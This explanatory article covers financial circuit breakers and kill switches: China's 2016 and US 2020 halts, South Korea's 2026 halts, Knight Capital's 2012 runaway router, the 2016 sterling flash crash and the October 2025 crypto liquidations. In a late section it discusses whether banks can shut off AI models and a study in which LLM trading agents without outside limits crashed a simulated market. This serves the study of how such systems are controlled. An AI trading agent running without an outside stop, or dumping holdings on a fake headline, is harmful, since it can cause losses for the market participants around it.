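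Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in a much longer record. In the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, they tested their model on every E-mini trade from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's account of the study, as the market came closer to a threshold, volatility rose faster and faster, sharp falls became more likely, and trading increased. These results fit the model's magnet effect, but they don't show how much of the volatility it caused, because the distance to the threshold also measures how far the market has already fallen that day, and volatility rises in deep falls with or without a circuit breaker.

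Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine whole-market halts in six countries in March 2020. They found that price movements accelerated as the limit approached, but trading volume fell before most of the halts. If sellers had been rushing to get out, volume should have risen, as it did in China. A fast price drop on low volume suggests instead that buyers were holding back. They had a reason to wait, because anyone who buys just before a halt can't sell until it ends.

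The studies disagree about whether people trade more or less before a halt, but they mostly agree that trading changes. There is weaker evidence for a magnet effect strong enough to cause halts that would not otherwise have happened, and the four US halts of March 2020 are too few to prove it.

### The distance to the next threshold

After the first halt on 4 January 2016, Chinese investors knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next morning. After a first halt in March 2020, American investors were 6 points away from another 15-minute halt and 13 points away from a halt for the rest of the day. By both Subrahmanyam's and Chen's reasoning, Chinese investors had far more reason to sell at once.

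The only earlier US case, on 27 October 1997, looks more like China's:

| Halt | First threshold | Next threshold | Gap | Time from restart to next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1%, market closed for the day | 2.6 points | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7%, market closed for the day | 2 points | under 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7%, market closed for the day | 2 points | about 1 minute |
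| US, March 2020 (four halts) | 7% | 13%, 15-minute halt | 6 points | never reached |

In all three cases with a narrow gap, the market closed early. The Working Group notes that people in the industry blamed the 1997 closure partly on thresholds that were too close together and on a second threshold that ended trading for the day. China adopted nearly the same arrangement 18 years later.

If the threshold for closing a market is only slightly above the threshold for pausing it, the market can close even if nobody hurries to sell. After each US halt in March 2020, the S&P 500's loss for the day reached at least 8 percent, compared with the 7 percent that triggered the halt. If a 9 percent fall had closed the market, and prices had otherwise been the same, trading would have ended early on 12, 16 and 18 March. With China's thresholds, it would have ended early on all four days. An early close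 on 18 March would have made investors miss a recovery from a loss of 9.83 percent to one of 5.2 percent.

Chinese share prices were also more volatile than American ones to begin with, so a fall of 5 percent was less unusual there and was weaker evidence that something was wrong with the market. Chen told Vereckey that China should have set its thresholds wider than the American ones, not tighter. The rule was also new to Chinese investors. Three cases from two countries can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the narrow gap between China's two thresholds, but the gap is the simplest explanation for how fast prices fell after trading resumed.

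### When everybody knows the rule

The data processors publish the exact thresholds every morning, and traders and their programs change their behaviour in response. Some sell early, as the higher volume in China suggests, while others hold back, as the World Federation of Exchanges found. Dealers who feared a whole-market halt on 24 August 2015 bought fewer funds than they wanted to.

Experience can also make halts work better. After the first halt in March 2020, some firms were unsure how each exchange handled orders during the break. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, and the Working Group thinks practice was one reason, along with the gentler fall that day and all shares having already been trading. It recommended requiring more firms to take part in a yearly test, in which they receive the halt messages and send in orders for the restart.

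Old data are a poor guide to how often a new threshold will halt trading, because traders adapt to the threshold. Suppose a regulator finds that the market fell 5 percent on ten days in the past decade, and concludes that a 5 percent threshold would halt trading about once a year. Traders had no halt to fear on those ten days. With the threshold in place, some days that would have ended with a loss of 4.5 percent may reach 5 percent. Chen and colleagues warn that regulators who rely on such data will underestimate how often trading will halt and may set the threshold too low.

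### South Korea in 2026

South Korea halts its main share market for 20 minutes when the KOSPI index has been at least 8 percent below the previous close for more than a minute. It did so six times from 2000 through 2025, with no halts in 2025 itself, and at least nine times in 2026.

The first halt of the year came on 4 March, when the exchange also stopped trading on KOSDAQ, its market for smaller technology companies, The Korea Times reported in *KRX activates circuit breaker on KOSPI, KOSDAQ* (2026). The KOSPI kept falling after trading resumed and closed down 12.06 percent, its worst day ever, according to Bloomingbit's *A ‘promised rebound’ within 30 days*. On the days of the six earlier halts, it had closed down 8.72 percent on average, not far below the level that triggers a halt.

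The halt on 29 July was the eighth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted four halts in July, which would bring the year's total to nine by the end of that month. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported another on 6 November, during a sell-off in technology shares.

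These halts should allow a better test of the magnet effect than those of March 2020. At least six came hours after the opening, between about 11:20 a.m. and 2:33 p.m., so traders could watch the index approach the threshold. Researchers could compare trading in the hours before these halts with trading on days when the KOSPI fell 6 or 7 percent and then turned back.

Borrowed money may have played a part. In late May the exchange listed leveraged funds each tied to one chipmaker, Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix, and five of the year's first seven halts came after that (Financial News, 2026). A fund with $100 of investors' money might hold $200 of Samsung shares to double the share's daily return. If the share falls 8 percent, the fund loses $16, leaving $84 of investors' money and $184 of shares. It then has to sell $16 of shares to get back to twice its investors' money. Like the portfolio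 insurers of 1987, it sells because a formula requires it, whether or not a halt is near.

The timing suggests a link between the funds and the halts, though two halts came before the funds existed and there was plenty of other bad news. Investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off, and the halt on 13 July followed an exchange of strikes between the United States and Iran.

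## Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty program that market halts did not stop

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because one of its programs kept sending orders that no customer wanted. The program ran for about 45 minutes and traded in 154 stocks, and the exchanges' circuit breakers paused trading in five of them.

The fault was inside a single firm, so even a well-timed market halt would have been too broad, stopping thousands of traders who had done nothing wrong. Knight needed a kill switch, which cuts off a single firm or system while everyone else keeps trading.

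The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### An old function on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent those to the exchanges. In 2012 it still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and never retested Power Peg. From then on, if Power Peg was switched on, a customer's order for 100 shares would make it buy 100 shares again and again.

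In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched the old function on. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers by mistake. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed. Setting the flag to "yes" now ran the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

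Knight had a chance to catch this before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The faulty code received 212 customer orders. The router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares, or about 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that record.

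The times below come from the SEC's order, from *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012), and from a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's system sends the first of the 97 e-mails |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the unwanted trading begins |
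| about 9:35 | The New York Stock Exchange calls Knight about strange price swings |
| 9:58 | Trading volume on the exchange peaks at six times its recent average |
| about 10:15 | The unwanted trading has ended |

### Why price triggers missed it

The S&P 500 closed only 0.3 percent lower that day, so the whole-market breaker was never close to its threshold. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Its buying raised some prices and its selling lowered others, and much of that cancels out in an index.

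The single-stock pauses then in force, under the stopgap rule of 2010, applied only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. The exchanges had left out the start and end of the day so that pauses would not interfere with their opening and closing procedures, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Trading Pauses* (2010). The broker TD Ameritrade had objected that many small investors' orders trade at the opening and deserved the same protection. Knight's program therefore could not trigger a pause in any stock during the first 15 of its 45 minutes.

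The second gap was the size of the price move needed to trigger a pause. The 10 percent trigger covered only large companies and some funds. FINRA's *Trading Pause Rule Expanded to All NMS Stocks* (2011) explains that nearly all other securities had to move by 30 percent within five minutes, and shares below $1 by 50 percent. In a 2010 letter to the SEC, Knight itself had recommended a threshold of at least 15 percent. On 1 August its trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 percent. Many of these were probably small companies, whose shares could move by 25 percent without triggering a pause.

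The five stocks that did pause were CoreLogic, China Cord Blood, Kronos Worldwide, Trinity Industries and Molycorp, according to Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*. Wizzard Software was not among them, although its shares rose from the previous close of $3.50 to $14.76. Either most of that rise came before 9:45, or it was gradual enough to stay under 30 percent in any five minutes.

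The exchange cancelled trades in six stocks, far fewer than in 2010, and only those at prices at least 30 percent away from the day's opening price. Press reports listed the stocks but not the number of trades. Knight had to honor nearly all of its trades, which was hard on Knight but fair to the dealers on the other side, who could not have known that the orders were a mistake.

In a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012), SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said that the new circuit breakers and the clearer rules on cancelling trades had helped to limit the damage. They may well have helped investors in the most distorted stocks, but they did very little for Knight, because its program kept trading in the other 149 stocks when five were paused.

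A trigger based on something other than price would have reacted much sooner. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues calculated that volume on the New York exchange was 116 percent above its recent average by the third minute. Knight's own data showed the problem even more clearly, since its router was receiving a few hundred orders and sending out millions. The exchanges could not see that mismatch because they received only the child orders the router sent out, not the customers' original orders.

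### Ten million dollars a minute

Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports a final figure of $461.1 million, or about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes.

If the loss had grown evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved about $410 million. Five minutes is a plausible target, because the exchange made its first call at about that point. A stop after one minute would have saved another $41 million, so most of the loss could have been prevented without stopping within seconds.

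The loss probably grew unevenly. Volume was only 12 percent above average in the first minute and did not peak until 9:58, and Knight made the fault worse in the meantime. A stop at 9:35 would therefore probably have saved more than $410 million. The estimate is rough because much of the loss came later, when Knight got rid of the shares.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Traders at other firms were baffled that Knight took so long to stop the faulty program. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him. Howard Tai of the research company Aite Group said every firm he had worked for had an automatic kill switch as a last resort.

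Knight had automatic shutdowns too, but they only stopped certain strategies of one trading group when those strategies' losses passed a limit. The router had no automatic shutdown. Knight's staff could presumably have disconnected it by hand, and the SEC's findings suggest several reasons why they did not.

Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but could not tell where. At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that temporarily held shares from several sources, so the position did not show that the router was the cause. The monitoring screen displayed positions but not the limits on them, sent no automatic warnings, and fell behind when volume was high. Bloomberg News reported that staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause.

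Knight also had no written procedure for a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without that guidance, an employee who disconnected the router would have interrupted real customers' orders on his own authority, before anyone knew whether the router was to blame. The SEC's order doesn't record what any employee was thinking, but people in that position would understandably keep looking for the cause.

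Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was trading. Because the trouble had started on the day of a software change, they reasonably guessed that the new code was the cause and removed it from the seven servers that had it. Those servers went back to Power Peg, and customers' orders still carried the flag that switched it on. Orders that the seven servers would have handled correctly now set off the same endless buying and selling. If staff had disconnected the router first, they could have made the same wrong guess without sending any extra orders.

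It is not entirely clear who ended the trading. The SEC says Knight stopped sending the orders. According to the press report quoted on Slashdot, which relies on unnamed people, the exchange called the firm several times and then decided to shut it off. If that is right, the final stop came from people outside Knight who could not see its systems but could see what its orders were doing to prices.

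### Checks before an order leaves

The United States already had a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. A broker with a direct connection to an exchange must have automatic controls that:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- block orders with an obviously wrong price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period
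- block orders that look like duplicates

The broker must also review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

These checks compare the trades a firm is about to make with what it can afford or could plausibly intend. They can therefore stop a program even when its trades leave prices unchanged, whereas a circuit breaker acts only after the market moves.

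Knight had many such checks, but they came before the router, where the fault was. The 212 orders passed through them as ordinary small orders, and nothing examined the millions of child orders that the router sent out. One price limit did carry over to child orders, but it didn't apply here because customers had sent the original orders before the market opened.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The account ended the episode with about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. At an even pace, the program would have passed the limit in about one second.

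The firm had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. It paid a $12 million penalty in 2013 for breaking the rule, in a case the SEC called its first enforcement action under the rule.

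Since January 2018, EU rules have also required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use, in case the checks fail. That would have helped Knight only partly, because it removes only orders that are still waiting. A program like Power Peg keeps sending new orders, many of which trade immediately, so the firm also has to stop the program.

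### The positions that remained

When the orders stopped, Knight still had the $6.65 billion of positions. It had to sell the shares it had bought by mistake and buy back the ones it had sold without owning them. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) explains that Knight's own orders had pushed up the prices of many shares it bought, and that those prices fell back before or while Knight sold the shares. The total loss was about 7 percent of the value of the positions.

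Knight could not wait for better prices because its capital was badly depleted and further price moves in the 154 stocks could add to its losses. Goldman Sachs agreed to take over the shares at a discount. Within days Knight also needed a $400 million rescue, which gave most of the company to a group of investors led by the investment bank Jefferies. In July 2013 Knight merged with Getco, another trading firm.

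A kill switch that blocks every order a firm sends also blocks the orders that would reduce its positions, so before using it the firm needs another way to trade, or another firm to trade for it. Knight also had to tell its customers to send their orders elsewhere, which they could do easily because other brokers offered the same service.

### Whether banks can switch off their AI models

Banks increasingly use AI in lending, fraud detection and debt collection. In 2026, American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* attributed its figure to a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and advice to banks. The headline misstates what the survey measured.

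Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) reports an April survey of 230 US banking professionals. Respondents were asked which area of AI incident response their institution was "least prepared" in, and each chose one of four answers. About 38 percent chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34 percent chose kill-switch protocols, for a total of 72 percent.

About a third of the 230 respondents considered shutting off a model their bank's weakest point in an AI incident, but nobody asked them whether their bank had a kill switch. A respondent whose bank has one but has never tested it might have chosen that answer, and someone whose bank has none might have chosen regulatory reporting because it seemed even worse. Some respondents may also work for the same bank, so how many banks could not shut off a model is unknown. Corporate Compliance Insights described the result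 correctly, but the mistaken version has reached academic work, including the paper by Wang and Saxena discussed below.

The consultants American Banker interviewed worried more about how banks would use a switch than whether they had one. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, said a bank must decide in advance who has the authority, what the trigger is and what replaces the model, and that an untested switch "isn't a control". Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US deposit insurer, used Knight as his example of runaway automation, but warned that pulling a model out of payments or fraud screening with no fallback causes its own incident. He would slow the model down first, then restrict it, then have people approve its actions, and stop it completely only if those steps failed.

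Knight's case supports Chabria's list, since the firm had settled none of the items on it. Meghji's gradual steps may not have suited Knight, which was losing $10 million a minute and making 1,500 trades a second, too many for people to review. They fit a lending model better, because a bank can often delay a loan decision by a day without losing much money.

US bank regulators have given little direction. They revised their guidance on models in April 2026 but left out generative AI and AI agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving".

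The evidence is better for published designs of AI trading agents, because researchers can read the papers and the code. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 academic designs built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. None described a way to interrupt trading without first waiting for the model to respond. Seven had released code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. This is similar to Knight's mistake of placing no check after the component that might fail.

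Wang and Saxena also simulated a market in which 400 agents read the same fake headline. The agents sold everything at once and the price crashed in every run, but the US single-stock pause did not start in any of 300 runs. Freezing the agents' orders without input from the model prevented the crash, and so did hard loss limits. The simulation is a good argument for controls outside the model. However, real markets also contain buyers who might have doubted the headline, and banks may build systems with limits that the academic designs lack.

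## Partial halts and missing halts: sterling in 2016, crypto markets in 2025

Nobody can halt all trading in currencies or cryptocurrencies the way US exchanges can halt all trading in shares. On 7 October 2016 the pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar in less than a minute, and one futures exchange halted trading while dozens of other venues carried on. When crypto markets crashed on 10 October 2025, there was no common halt, and most of the venues that stopped did so because something had broken.

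### The pound after midnight

Currency dealers trade with each other on 60 or 70 electronic platforms rather than on one central exchange. In 2016 the two main platforms for spot trading, where dealers exchange the currencies themselves, had no circuit breakers. CME had them for its sterling futures, but it probably handled only 5 to 10 percent of sterling trading, or somewhat more at quiet times. The main account is *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by central bankers who meet at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

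The times below are in UK time, and the spot prices come from the Thomson Reuters platform.

| Time | Spot price of a pound | CME sterling futures |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | $1.2600, and heavy selling begins | Trading normally |
| 00:07:15 | $1.24 | Halt for 10 seconds after a large move within two seconds |
| 00:07:29 | Still falling | Reach the day's lower limit, about $1.2217, and cannot trade below it |
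| 00:07:34 | $1.20, with no buy orders left on several platforms | At the limit |
| 00:07:41 | $1.1491, the low on this platform | At the limit |
| 00:09:29 | Very few orders on either side | Halt for two minutes |
| 00:11:29 | Still unsettled | Restart with a lower limit |
| 00:11:57 | Still unsettled | Halt for another 10 seconds |
| about 00:20 | About 2.2 percent below the starting price | Settled at a similar level |

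Halts or price limits restricted trading in sterling futures for all but 32 seconds of the nearly five minutes from the start of the first halt to the end of the last.

Nobody has established who started the selling. Some of it probably came from banks that had sold options on the pound and protected themselves by selling more pounds as the price fell. Stop orders added to the selling. The Bank of England estimated from 12 banks' data that such hedges and client orders could have required about £3.5 billion of sales during the fall. Only a little over £2 billion was traded on CME and the Reuters platform in the ten minutes around the fall.

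### How a halt in one place can hurt another

Suppose futures trade at $1.2400 and a dealer's program offers to buy a million pounds in the spot market at $1.2398. When somebody sells to it, the program sells futures a moment later and the dealer keeps $200. If CME halts futures trading, the program loses both its reference price and its way of offsetting the purchase. The dealer can now buy only if he is willing to hold a falling currency, so the program lowers its bid to $1.2300 or stops bidding. Other dealers' programs use his quotes as a guide, so they lower or withdraw their bids too.

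A price limit can have much the same effect. Futures could not trade below $1.2217 for two minutes, and few people would pay that much when pounds cost less elsewhere.

The sterling halts removed some of the buyers' tools, but most sellers could still sell in the spot market. This is the main difference from CME's E-mini halt in 2010, which also stopped sellers of that contract.

Whether this happened is less certain. BIS reports that some dealers "are thought to rely on the CME" for prices, that the halts probably made quoting harder for them, and that this may have made the disruption worse. It also says that nobody can separate the effect of the first halt from that of the price drop just before it.

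More than four fifths of the fall came in the 26 seconds after CME halted, but this timing is consistent with either explanation. The pound was at $1.24 when the halt began, and the largest wave of potential selling in the banks' data was due just below that price, so the fall would be expected to speed up then whether or not the halt contributed.

Bank of England researchers tried to calculate how much of the fall the selling itself could explain. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) reports that sell orders on the Reuters platform were consistent with a fall of 1.03 to 2.87 percent. The pound's drop of 1.8 percent in the first 15 seconds fits that range, but the rest of the fall is far outside it. The working paper behind these figures, *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (Noss, Pedace and colleagues, 2017), suggests that this might support the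 theory that CME's halt amplified the fall. But anything else that drove buyers away could also explain the rest of the fall, and data from one platform can miss heavy selling on the others.

US government bonds had a similar jolt on 15 October 2014. CME did not halt its bond futures that day, and dealers kept their buying and selling prices close together throughout. The comparison with sterling is limited, because the bond jolt came in the morning, when many people were trading, while the pound fell at one of the quietest hours of the day.

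Many dealers' own trading programs also halted, for two to 30 minutes. Some restarted automatically, but many needed a manager's approval. The people on duty were often less experienced in trading sterling and had lower risk limits than their colleagues in London, so they were poorly placed to take over.

The episode is consistent with the Brady report's argument that linked markets should halt together. No authority could order a joint halt in currency markets, so the BIS suggested that firms consider controls to help their trading programs handle the loss of prices from a public venue.

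### Forced liquidation and auto-deleveraging

Much crypto trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the coin's. Traders put up only a small part of a position's value as collateral, and some exchanges let them hold positions up to 125 times as large as that collateral. Trading volume reached $61.7 trillion in 2025, according to figures from the data company CryptoQuant cited in *Trump administration’s embrace of “perp” futures sets off risk alarms* (Matthews and Lang, 2026).

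An exchange that allows this must make sure that losers can pay winners. Its main tool is forced liquidation, which closes a losing position before the trader's collateral runs out. If that fails, the exchange can turn to auto-deleveraging, which closes winning traders' positions to cover what the losers cannot pay. The example below uses much the same figures as Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, the first formal study of the practice:

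1. A trader puts up $1,000 and buys futures on 100 coins at $100 each, a position of $10,000. Every dollar off the price now costs her $100.
2. At $91 she has $100 left, and the exchange starts selling her position for whatever it can get. If it gets more than $90 a coin, her own money covers the loss.
3. There are hardly any buyers, and the price jumps from $90 to $88 before the exchange has sold anything. Her loss is now $1,200, which is $200 more than she put up.
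4. The exchange pays the $200 from its insurance fund, if the fund has enough money.
5. If it does not, the exchange picks a trader who bet on a fall, for example by selling futures on 100 coins at $100. It closes his position against hers at $90. She loses exactly her $1,000. He makes $1,000 instead of the $1,200 he would have made at the market price, and he gains nothing if the price falls further.

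Liquidations can spread from one trader to the next. A trader who bought at $97 with the same leverage reaches their liquidation threshold at about $88.27, so at $88 the exchange has to sell that position too. That sale pushes the price towards the next trader's threshold.

The details vary by exchange. Hyperliquid, a large exchange that runs on its own blockchain, first sends a losing trader's position to the order book, and a pooled fund takes over the position if the trader's remaining money falls too low, according to its *Liquidations*. If the account still goes below zero, the exchange closes winning traders' positions at the last price it calculated before that happened, according to its *Auto-deleveraging*.

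Exchanges usually rank the winning traders by profit multiplied by leverage and choose from the top of the list. BitMEX introduced this ranking in 2016, and Chitra estimates that the exchanges using it account for well over 95 percent of trading volume.

But a trader at the top of the list may not have been betting on a fall. A dealer who owns 100 coins and has sold futures on 100 coins neither gains nor loses when the price drops. If the exchange closes his futures at $90, he is left with 100 coins in a falling market and has to sell them or quickly find another hedge. After that, he may not want to quote prices.

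This may explain why market makers lost so much in October 2025. Jaupi reports in *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* that BitMEX blamed the losses on an "ADL Feedback Loop" (ADL is short for auto-deleveraging) and said they fell more heavily on professional market makers than on small traders.

### Ten billion dollars, nineteen billion or more

At 4:50 p.m. New York time on Friday 10 October 2025, with the US share market closed for the weekend, President Trump threatened China with an additional 100 percent tariff. Bitcoin lost at least 10 percent within minutes. Smaller coins fell much further, by a median of about 54 percent according to the trading firm Wintermute. On Binance, the largest crypto exchange, a coin called Cosmos briefly appeared to drop from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent. These figures come from Molly White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*.

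The usual estimate of the liquidations, $19.1 billion from 1.6 million traders, comes from the data company CoinGlass, which said the true figure was probably much higher because Binance reports only one liquidation per second. Jeff Yan, a co-founder of Hyperliquid, said this could hide 99 out of 100 liquidations in a busy moment, according to The Block's *Hyperliquid founder criticizes CEXs for underreporting liquidation data after market wipeout* (2025). Yan competes with Binance, but CoinGlass also described the reporting gap.

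Amberdata's *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* gives a much lower count of $9.89 billion by 11 p.m. New York time, with 70 percent of it in the first 40 minutes. CoinGecko, another data company, mixed the two counts and described the $6.93 billion from those 40 minutes as 70 percent of more than $19 billion, when it is about 36 percent.

The reporting gap also makes it hard to compare exchanges. Hyperliquid liquidated more than $10 billion and Binance about $2.4 billion, according to CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade*, but Binance's total may be low only because its public data omit so much. *Where does the criticality live* (2026) notes that Binance no longer publishes its detailed liquidation files, so outsiders cannot easily check.

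All these totals measure the size of the positions, which is much larger than the traders' losses. The trader in the example would add roughly $9,000 to the count, although she lost $1,000.

Auto-deleveraging on Hyperliquid closed another $2.1 billion of positions within 12 minutes. Chitra calculated that about $654 million of this was unnecessary and cost winning traders between $45 million and $52 million in profits. His comparison suggests that Binance overused auto-deleveraging far more than Hyperliquid did. Binance drew about $188 million from its insurance fund that day, but by White's account the fund still held around $1 billion afterwards.

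### Outages, and one real halt

Hyperliquid kept trading. Binance's website went down at one point, and customers complained of frozen accounts and failed stop orders. Many Coinbase customers said they could not trade at all, while the company reported only delays. Kraken and Robinhood had similar trouble, and OKX, Bitget and MEXC had intermittent outages or wrong prices.

An outage of this kind can be worse than a proper halt, which would also have stopped the liquidations. Some customers could not add collateral or close their positions while the exchange liquidated them. Baumgartner has studied a similar case on Binance on 19 May 2021, when liquidations continued although traders could not trade.

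Some people suspected that exchanges had gone offline on purpose to limit their own losses. White finds it suspicious that supposedly sophisticated exchanges so often have glitches or announce urgent maintenance, even in much calmer markets, but there is no proof that any exchange went offline on purpose that day. If exchanges published the conditions that trigger a halt, customers could at least check whether an exchange had a reason to stop.

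One venue, dYdX, did halt completely. Its software has a failsafe that stops the whole system if a pool of collateral appears to have a negative balance, so that nobody can withdraw money that does not exist. At about 5:35 p.m. a single liquidation closed every open position in one small market. The software then moved money between pools in the wrong order and reported a negative balance. This was a false alarm, because the insurance fund had more than enough to cover the loss, but trading, price updates and liquidations stopped for eight hours.

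Restarting was slow because no one person could do it. Independent operators called validators run dYdX's software on their own computers, and any change needs the agreement of validators with 67 percent of the voting power. Engineers wrote a correction quickly but had to wait for enough validators to install it. When trading restarted at 1:41 a.m., some validators had forgotten to restart the program that supplies prices, so the exchange briefly used old prices. In its own review, *October 2025* (2025), dYdX admits that coordination should have been faster and invites traders to claim compensation.

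### Why there is no common off switch

On exchanges like dYdX, the rules for trading and liquidation are written as a program. Anyone can send it an order, and it executes the order without approval from whoever wrote the program. To stop it, a regulator would have to persuade a large number of validators, perhaps in many countries, to act within minutes.

Some exchanges with such a program are easier to stop. A fairly small group controls some of Hyperliquid's operations, and Chitra observes that after earlier incidents this allowed emergency measures that would have been nearly impossible on a fully decentralised exchange. Companies like Binance and Coinbase can switch off their own matching engines.

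Most of the big venues could halt themselves, but nobody can make them do it together. An exchange that halts alone may also cause the same problem that CME's halt caused in sterling. Hyperliquid decides whom to liquidate partly from prices on other exchanges, so if those exchanges stopped, it would have to continue with less information. Dealers who hedge on one exchange and quote on another would lose their hedge if the first one halted.

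### Whether a halt would have helped

White counts the lack of circuit breakers among the causes of the crash, along with extreme leverage and fragile technology. Forced sales go through however bad the price, and buyers had no time to respond. Reverre, writing for the London Stock Exchange Group, similarly complains that forced liquidations put more strain on the market "precisely at the wrong time".

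In Amberdata's data, the worst minute came 25 minutes after Trump's announcement, with $3.2 billion of liquidations. A halt across every venue in the first few minutes would have come before most of the damage.

Some of that damage also came from plainly wrong prices. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to $0.65 on Binance, so traders' USDe collateral appeared to lose about a third of its value. According to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025), Binance acknowledged technical problems and paid about $283 million to affected customers, then promised another $300 million for people it had liquidated and $100 million in loans for institutions. A price band that accounted for other exchanges' prices might have prevented many of these liquidations without stopping the market.

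In *October’s crash shows crypto has come of age*, Jenna Wright takes the opposite view and calls the crash a stress test that the market broadly passed. She works for LMAX Group, which runs trading venues, so she is not neutral. But the worst was over within an hour, and no collapse on the scale of 2022 followed. Bitcoin fell below $105,000 on Friday but was back above $115,000 by Monday morning. Buyers could step in at once, and holders could sell on a Friday evening, at least where the exchange was working.

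High leverage is a better argument against a halt than the quick recovery. Suppose the exchange in the earlier example had halted trading at $91 and restarted at $85. The trader would have owed $500 more than she had, compared with $200 at $88, and the exchange would have had to take more from the winning traders. If she had put up half the value of her position, her deposit would have easily covered the loss. A halt is riskier on an exchange that allows high leverage, unless the price recovers while trading is stopped.

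In a simulation of AI trading agents, Wang and Saxena found that a loss limit should stop an agent from trading without selling its holdings. Even with such limits, the market crashed in 6 percent of the runs in which 400 agents read a fake headline, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money. Crypto exchanges instead sell a trader's holdings at the limit, because a trader with borrowed money may soon owe more than she has. These forced sales add to other traders' losses.

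Investors in US shares in effect had a halt until Monday because the market was closed. Trump softened his threat on Sunday, so they were lucky that they couldn't trade. If he had carried it out, they would still have been holding their shares after crypto traders had sold.

Continuous trading was also followed by only a partial recovery. Chitra found that the total value of open positions on Hyperliquid was still down by nearly half at the end of November, though it had recovered on Binance. Crypto prices kept falling into December, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025), but there is no way to tell how much a halt in October would have changed that.

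A joint halt that also froze liquidations would probably have prevented many of the worst trades, but a halt on one exchange might have made things worse. Lower leverage would have helped in either case. No crypto crash has involved a joint halt, so there is no case to compare with. CoinDesk's *Does Crypto Need Circuit Breakers* described calls for one after bitcoin fell 21 percent in a dozen minutes on 12 March 2020, a day when US share trading did halt.

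### New US rules in 2026

US regulators have since moved to supervise more of this trading, but there is little sign of a common halt. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed a new category of exchange for crypto trading with borrowed money, but it cannot force anyone to use such exchanges without a new law from Congress, as Shubnell (2026) explains in *CFTC proposes new federal framework for leveraged retail crypto trading*. Exchanges that chose to join would have duties concerning market manipulation, customers' funds and proof of reserves, according to International Business Times' *CFTC Moves To Bring More Crypto Trading Under Federal Oversight* (2026).

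The nearest change for tokenised shares (shares recorded on a blockchain) is the SEC's June 2026 proposal to drop two rules about how exchanges treat each other's prices. The proposal could affect trading in these shares, according to NewsBTC's *SEC Proposes Reg NMS Rule Changes That Could Affect Tokenized Stock Trading* (2026), but neither rule is a circuit breaker.

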